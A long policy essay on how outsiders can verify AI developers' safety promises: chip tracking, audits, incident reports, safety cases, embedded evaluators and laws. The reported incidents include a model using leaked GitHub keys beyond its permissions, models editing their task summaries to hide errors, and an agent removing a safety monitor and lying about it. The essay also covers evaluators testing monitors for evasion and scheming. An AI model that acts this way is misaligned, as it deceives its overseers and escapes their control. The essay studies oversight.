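Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Secret data centers are hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factory and track them from there.

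Servers in known places could eventually check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, would put the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. A cheater who extracted the key could make a different device answer in its place, so this method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

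Inspectors who know where the chips are also need to know what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center's operator records its work, lets inspectors verify the records, and shows that too little unexplained computing time remains for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors verify the use of 6.5 million. If a forbidden run needs 2 million chip-hours, the remaining 700,000 are not enough. But the same gap each month would add up to 2.1 million chip-hours in three months, so inspectors have to keep a running total.

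Verifiers could check the records by repeating a random sample of the work. If they repeat 1 percent of all jobs, a developer that falsifies one record will almost certainly go undetected, while one that needs 300 false records to hide a large run has a 95 percent chance of getting caught. This assumes that repeating a job always exposes a false record. Developers would worry about secrets leaking, so verifiers would have to repeat the jobs in a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange.

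Other methods restrict the hardware or monitor it from inside. Inspectors could limit how much data passes in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology. In a more ambitious design, a secure processor attached to each chip compares the chip's memory with the declared work. An enclosure around them destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

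Their study focuses on pretraining, although they warned that agreements might later have to cover other stages. This has proved true, since the training that OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 was reinforcement learning. In much of reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, which may look more like ordinary use than pretraining does. An inspection system designed to detect only huge pretraining runs could miss it.

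Interviews and whistleblowers are the least technical methods and the best for checking completeness, because an employee may know about a project that appears in no record. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for a wide range of claims. But employees have to feel safe speaking. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation, and tells managers to pass concerns on promptly. This is another promise by the company whose conduct is in question, and staff who remember the threat to their equity may wait to see how the company treats the first person who raises a concern under the policy.

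Most of the methods in the study need years of research. But Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so inspectors allowed into the buildings could already do a lot.

### How much an audit can assure

Inspectors who check hardware learn little about whether managers ignored a warning or weakened a test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the whole company, covering how it makes safety decisions, protects its information and uses models internally. Auditors would see confidential details, such as how the company allocates computing power, and then publish conclusions that others could rely on.

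Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organization. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on company statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

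Nobody can currently provide the level of assurance that an observer who suspects concealment most needs. A second-level audit would still help, as long as the auditors stated plainly in their report what they had taken on trust. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems and could benefit if audits became standard, but they admit that the most valuable kind doesn't yet exist.

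Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. Without such conditions, customers could rely on a certificate for a system that the company has since replaced.

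### OpenAI's incident reports

Until outside checks improve, much of the evidence will come from developers. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in ways it hadn't intended. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then investigate and decide whether to make it public.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but set no deadline for complex ones. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Large investigations take time, especially when victims are involved, but this leaves the most serious incidents without a deadline for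 public disclosure. OpenAI could set a deadline for a short first notice and publish the full findings later.

Outsiders can check some of the reports better than others. While looking for earnings figures a user wanted, an unreleased model searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for exposed access keys and used them without permission. The keys' owners might have their own records of that use. By contrast, ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes 27 instances in which a model altered the summaries it used to continue its work. These left no trace outside OpenAI, so readers have only the company's account.

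The deadlines are hard to check because outsiders don't see when an employee flags a case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the six incidents to October 2025, 11 months before its disclosure, although OpenAI said the reports covered behavior it had observed in the last six months. OpenAI may have noticed the case late. If each report gave the dates of the event, its discovery and the first internal flag, readers could tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

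The greater weakness is that readers can't tell whether OpenAI published most of its known cases or a small fraction. OpenAI said that the six reports were not a full account, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes*. Suspicion is reasonable because of an earlier incident involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed its role shortly before the framework appeared, and Reuters had reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The incident also didn't clearly fall under the European code of practice that OpenAI had signed, whose deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm.

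*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident broadly enough to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. OpenAI's framework also covers such near misses, and the company says it will publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. Both improve on its earlier practice, which it called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI could go further by numbering every flagged case and regularly publishing how many it had disclosed, was still investigating or had decided to withhold. An outside checker with access to the full list could then review a sample of the withheld cases, but would miss any that employees hadn't noticed or flagged.

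### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers would struggle to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

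A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can test. The claim that a training run is safe might depend on three others: that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it tried, and that staff would stop the run in time. If each of these independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86 percent. Listing the claims separately helps a reviewer look for the weakest one, but a safety case doesn't reveal dangers that the developer never thought of or chose to leave out.

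OpenAI's guidelines propose several measures that would leave records. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report in Chinese, says that several senior managers would review each safety case, that any of them could veto the training run, and that the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. An inspector could compare the alert times with computing job records to see whether the run had paused.

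The guidelines also recommend storing records of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter. This protects the evidence from managers and also from the models, which could make a log unreliable even at an honest company. In one training exercise, IANS reports, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to its task summaries to hide errors or invent missing information. In October OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

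People inside OpenAI hold the vetoes, and they may hesitate to stop an important run. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases, and that an internal advisory group and a committee of its Foundation's board may review its decisions. If it publishes a safety case, outsiders can look for gaps in the argument, but they need access to test the evidence. The four groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may be able to do some of this testing. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could have a sound safety case for its training and none for its use by OpenAI's staff or customers.

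### Perplexity as a limit on development

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. AI companies usually keep these figures secret. Pachocki proposed this as a measure that developers could use to agree on limits.

A model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. The last column below converts each score into a typical probability (a geometric average), assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

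| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning. A numerical limit is precise enough that a developer can be found to have broken it. But Reuters found that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

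Outsiders can't readily reproduce OpenAI's scores, because the test text comes from the company's private code. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, scored its own model on the same text. This shows that two companies can share a test, but it doesn't confirm the scores of OpenAI's models. The comparison was possible because the two companies' models divided text into tokens in the same way. Otherwise, one model might split a passage into 250 tokens and score 0.8 on each, while another split it into 200 and scored 1.0, even though both predicted the whole passage equally well, with a total of 200. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that developers may need to measure per byte of text instead.

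A developer could also make a model far more capable without crossing a limit on perplexity. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, despite almost three years of progress between them. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length.

Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse than it is, the opposite of the temptation with an ordinary benchmark. It could cheat by submitting an early or weakened version. Secure hardware of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe could confirm that the model being tested was the one the developer was using.

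Publishing the figures still had a downside for OpenAI because, as Pachocki acknowledged, they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Ajeya Cotra of METR urged other companies to follow. Anthropic had not done so, and Zvi thinks that securities rules may make it risky for the company to publish such figures before 14 December, because it had recently sold shares to the public. If developers agree on a limit, a checker will have to confirm the score of each declared model and find out whether any developer has secretly trained a better one.

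## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its staff, systems and records. The evaluator may notice an undeclared model or a missing incident report, while a reviewer who only receives documents sees what the company chose to send. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

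### Reviews before the pledges

METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and dangers of AI models, takes part in both programs. Its earlier access was often narrow. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of ability. OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR made 17. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR disclosed this requirement, so readers knew that OpenAI had approved the text, but not whether OpenAI had changed it.

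METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. One of them, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, examined Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model scored too well on most autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. A survey of so few people, all judging their own company's product, is thin evidence, and METR pointed out how much depended on it.

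One METR employee also spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several new weaknesses. A reviewer who only read a finished report would have had little chance of finding them.

In May METR published a study of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts, explains that the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

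METR added that, except where it said otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the study covered only the four weeks ending on 16 March, and METR published it 64 days later. By then Anthropic had given selected partners a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI let evaluators publish less in a pilot that began on 21 July, the day it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one person for three weeks. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent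 right to disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future.

The researchers in this pilot had deep access, which helped OpenAI fix its monitoring, but they could publish little of what they saw. The public could learn only what the summary contained. When the summary came out on 22 October, it described a three-month-old system that OpenAI had already expanded.

### What an evaluator's approval is worth

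OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments protect against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one hopes to find. Assessments do this only if the assessor is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. An assessor that depends on the company for money or access has a reason to soften its criticism, and observers who know this should give its approval less weight.

The table shows by how much, using invented numbers. It assumes that observers start with a 20 percent belief that a company is safe.

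| | Independent assessor | Dependent assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a safe company | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of approving an unsafe company | 20% | 80% |
| Belief that the company is safe after approval | 53% | 23% |
| Belief that the company is safe after criticism | 3% | 6% |

Approval from an assessor who depends on the company is almost no evidence of safety, because such assessors approve nearly every company. Their criticism is still damaging, since they found a problem despite having reason to be lenient. A company that really is safe therefore has its own reason to want an assessor who is free to criticize it, because that assessor's approval would be stronger evidence.

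An assessor that depends on the company can favor it without lying, by choosing an easier question, softening a sentence or accepting the company's explanation for a missing log. An assessor that takes no fees can still be dependent if losing access to the company would end its research. A company can also get a mild assessment without applying pressure, by choosing an assessor already inclined to agree with it.

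Approval is also weaker evidence when the company controls publication. Suppose a company commissions three assessments from the independent assessors in the table and can block any it dislikes. A safe company will almost always get at least one favorable report, but an unsafe company will also get one 49 percent of the time. Observers who see one favorable report and don't know about the others should raise their belief that the company is safe to only 34 percent, instead of 53. If the company had to announce every assessment at the start, it couldn't hide the other two.

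### The pledges and the fight over publication

Amodei made his 12 September pledge in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman matched it the same day. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

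The comparison is apt in that an inspector who is always there sees ordinary working practice, not just what the bank has prepared for a yearly visit. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away, and the agency behind them can impose penalties. Bank inspectors can force a bank to change while keeping their findings confidential. METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends largely on what it may publish.

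Neither pledge had settled that question. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. One principle was that companies should have time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw, because an early report could help attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because attackers could not use that finding.

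In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. The dispute is partly a conflict between two legitimate interests. Information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters story. For example, details of how a company rewards its models during training might help a competitor and also explain why a model cheats.

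The companies also feared that evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Tight rules on devices and copying could address these risks without giving a company power over an evaluator's conclusions.

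Anthropic moved first. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose limits on their access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. It may have been persuaded by the arguments, or worried about the press coverage. Either way, Amodei's pledge probably helped METR. He had promised independent scrutiny, and Anthropic could hardly have described a program that way if it could block the reports.

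### How the two programs compare

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture.

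METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward. Since an unfavorable first-tier report might never appear, SecureBio's approval would be weaker evidence than METR's.

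OpenAI announced its program on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. It has four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | Task | Known length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
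| Goodfire | Examining models' inner workings during training | Not announced |

Apollo's work is the most fully described. Zvi quotes its terms, under which a team of six will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are specific enough that Apollo could find one false. It will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess.

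The next table compares the terms on the points that matter most for credibility.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the staff whom Apollo and Transluce may speak to |
| Internal messages | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | No access to Slack, where staff message one another |
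| Choice of questions | METR can assess risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope first |
| Publication | No veto, limited redactions | Varies, with redactions |
| Checking the company's own promises | Within reach, since METR can assess practices | Not part of any of the four tasks |

A narrow study can be rigorous and still miss what outsiders most want to know. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the selected training run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this project covers less. METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, but the two have not yet settled its scope.

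Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction may protect commercial secrets, but it also keeps the public from learning about models that no customer can test. Apollo has better terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

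An evaluator may also not be asked to check whether the company keeps its promises. Zvi thinks an evaluator's main job is to check whether a developer follows its own safety practices and commitments, but none of OpenAI's four assessors has this task. An evaluator with access to computing budgets and the right to publish could have reported the Superalignment shortfall long before journalists did.

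### Access to staff

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). As she reads it, only two of OpenAI's four assessors are really free to talk to employees.

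Whom an evaluator interviews matters as much as how many people they interview. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees know about a hidden incident and would mention it if asked. An evaluator who picks 20 employees at random has about an 18 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, and one who picks 100 has about a 65 percent chance. If the company picks the interviewees, it can reduce the chance to zero by leaving those ten out.

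An employee with relevant information could also go to the evaluators. At OpenAI, if someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee with a complaint about management would probably stay silent under this rule. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This makes the list more flexible, but it doesn't give employees a private way to come forward.

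Another rule bars Apollo from publishing what it hears, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This reduces the risk that Apollo will publish a rumor or an engineer's mistake. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is essential because OpenAI could otherwise suppress an awkward statement without consequence.

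Employees' willingness to speak also depends on what happened to colleagues who did. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators. The three say OpenAI dismissed them for advocating safety or for their contact with evaluators. OpenAI says they mishandled information.

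Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule by telling evaluators something the evaluators needed to know. To judge the case, an outsider would have to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed, and whether OpenAI had treated similar lapses the same way when no evaluator was involved. Until someone independent has examined this, the dismissals do not prove retaliation.

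Zvi notes that the dismissals may have a chilling effect on other employees whether or not they were justified. An employee who can't tell whether helping an evaluator would count as mishandling information will find it safest to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic has partly done this by encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

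### Whether OpenAI met its pledge

All three dismissed researchers regard OpenAI's program as a retreat from Altman's promise of "employee-like access". One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access and scope. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Dismissed employees may hold a grudge, but these two saw some of the preparations from inside, and the published terms support their main complaint.

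Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Ordinary employees face restrictions too, but they can usually write to colleagues without asking permission.

OpenAI denies that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors would receive "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". They may get source code, training data and early versions of models. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

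This reply is accurate but incomplete. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had helped to develop standards for testing models, but it doesn't cover how much of a company to open to evaluators. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI might start small, but not why it should offer less than Altman promised. "Employee-like access" is itself a rough standard, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could come much closer to it.

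The pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI may still fulfill it. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If the new agreements also give assessors access to internal messages and let them choose whom to interview, OpenAI will have a good case that the pilots were a first step. Zvi hopes they were, but notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the program to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement the company signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

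Observers also disagree about how voluntary the program was. Zvi credits OpenAI with starting it without being forced to, while ITPro writes that political pressure forced the company to act. This disagreement matters for judging OpenAI's intentions, but it doesn't affect what the assessors might find.

### Money and conflicts of interest

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, and because four developers took part in its May study, losing one wouldn't end its research. But an evaluator that has spent months building a close relationship with a company might still hesitate to risk it. METR's record is some reassurance, since it has published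 weaknesses in both companies' monitoring.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is harder to regard as independent. Anthropic is working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on evaluations and on tests designed to make models misbehave. Accenture also has commercial ties to Anthropic, so even if Faculty's staff worked scrupulously, Accenture could lose business by publishing a damaging report. Evaluators wrote an open letter about conflicts of interest.

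Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on what share of its revenue comes from its business with Anthropic, and on whether Faculty's managers benefit from that business. Publishing these facts would help outsiders judge Accenture's independence more than a general assurance would. In Anthropic's defense, it has given Accenture less access and fewer publication rights than it gave METR, and it isn't relying on Accenture alone. Large consulting firms can also supply more staff than a small nonprofit can.

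Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also in doubt. Its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks the project looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, outsiders should treat its work mainly as technical help for OpenAI, which could make the models safer without providing much of a check on the company.

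Evaluators' staff can have conflicts too, since someone who hopes to work for the developer later might go easy on it. Someone who moves straight from an evaluator to a rival developer might also take secrets along. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its rules for embedded assessments, and these could reduce both risks.

### How much six people can check

Six METR employees can't read everything Anthropic produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of resident inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reports, training records and test results. He still thinks the access is a real step forward, and wants Anthropic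 to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomes the arrangement without such reservations and hopes it will become standard.

Money is probably not METR's main constraint. If one evaluator costs $500,000 a year (an assumed figure), $71 million would pay for six people at each of four companies for almost six years. METR also has to pay for its other research, but it may not find 24 people who understand frontier models well enough and have no ties to the companies that build them.

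Evaluators can use AI agents to read more, as the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack did. But Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on the team, wrote that the agents' analyses were often incomplete, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and the team had few chances to check them in its six days on site. If an evaluator uses a developer's own model to search for misbehavior by that model, the model might also miss or conceal the evidence.

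A small team can still deter misconduct if it chooses what to examine and the company can't predict its choice. A manager who wants to hide one weakened test then has to worry that the team will open any file that reveals it. This deterrent disappears if the company prepares the material in advance. METR's broad access at Anthropic may therefore matter more than the size of its team, and widening the scope of OpenAI's pilots would help more than adding staff to them.

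### What evaluators have published since the pledges

METR published four relevant reports in the eight weeks after the pledges: a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and findings from the summer pilot at OpenAI. The pilot took place before the pledges, and METR had already been testing Anthropic's models and reviewing its reports under earlier arrangements. The four reports therefore show that METR remained active, but they provide little evidence of how well the new terms work.

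One of the reviews, from 5 November, covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Later that month, NPR said that a recent report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development had alarmed people in the field. Outside evaluators can thus bring a company's internal practices into public debate even when nobody has accused it of breaking a promise.

METR's first broad assessment from inside Anthropic will be a better test of the new terms. METR has said that its report will describe the limits on its scope and access. If METR disputes a redaction, outsiders will learn whether Anthropic tolerates public disagreement from an evaluator working in its offices. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI could end around the new year and Apollo's four months there in mid-March 2027, if both started when OpenAI announced them. Apollo's reports should show how often OpenAI refused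 to confirm what its employees had said.

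## Laws, charters and lawsuits that bind AI developers

METR can publish what it finds inside Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or order it to change anything. A court or regulator may be able to do both. Fines and court orders raise the loss from breaking a promise (L in the condition G < p × L). Officials who can demand documents and question staff under oath raise the chance of detection, p. A law can also stop a developer from rewriting a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. The most prominent arrangement that now applies to AI developers does none of these things, and few of the others do all of them.

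### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. It also agrees to appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems.

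The Accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the Accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an assessor it expects to be lenient. The assessor reports to the company's board, and none of the Accord's four layers mentions publishing the results.

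The companies agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a strict clause that a single break-in would violate. The Accord gives nobody the power to punish a violation, but other laws may apply. A company that falsely tells the public it has these controls could face a claim for deceptive statements. California now makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's earlier assurances. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later, which will make it harder for them to argue that such duties are unworkable.

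### Trusts and board committees

A developer can also bind itself through its corporate structure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. They can therefore replace directors who let the company break its promises. But when Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Only the company and certain large, long-standing shareholders could go to court to enforce the arrangement, so a customer or government that had relied on an Anthropic promise could not.

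Outsiders have more power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have complicated or possibly stopped the change, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025). In September 2025, they told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

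In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release, and its chair can't sit on the company's board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI agreed to these conditions with both states, so it can't drop them by editing a policy on its website.

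*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to appoint one more director who didn't also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The promise set a number and a date, and a state official could check it. It worked as intended, but the number was low. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board. If they voted to halt a release, they would also have to answer for the lost revenue as directors of the company.

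The attorneys general had the most leverage before they consented in 2025, when they could have withheld approval. They can still enforce the conditions, but only by proving a breach. Other people can only petition them. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

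### What the statutes require

Statutes apply to a developer whether or not it has agreed to anything.

| Law | Main duties | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier safety law | Outside audits | Audits start in 2028 |
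| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents to regulators | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits | A bill in the House of Representatives |

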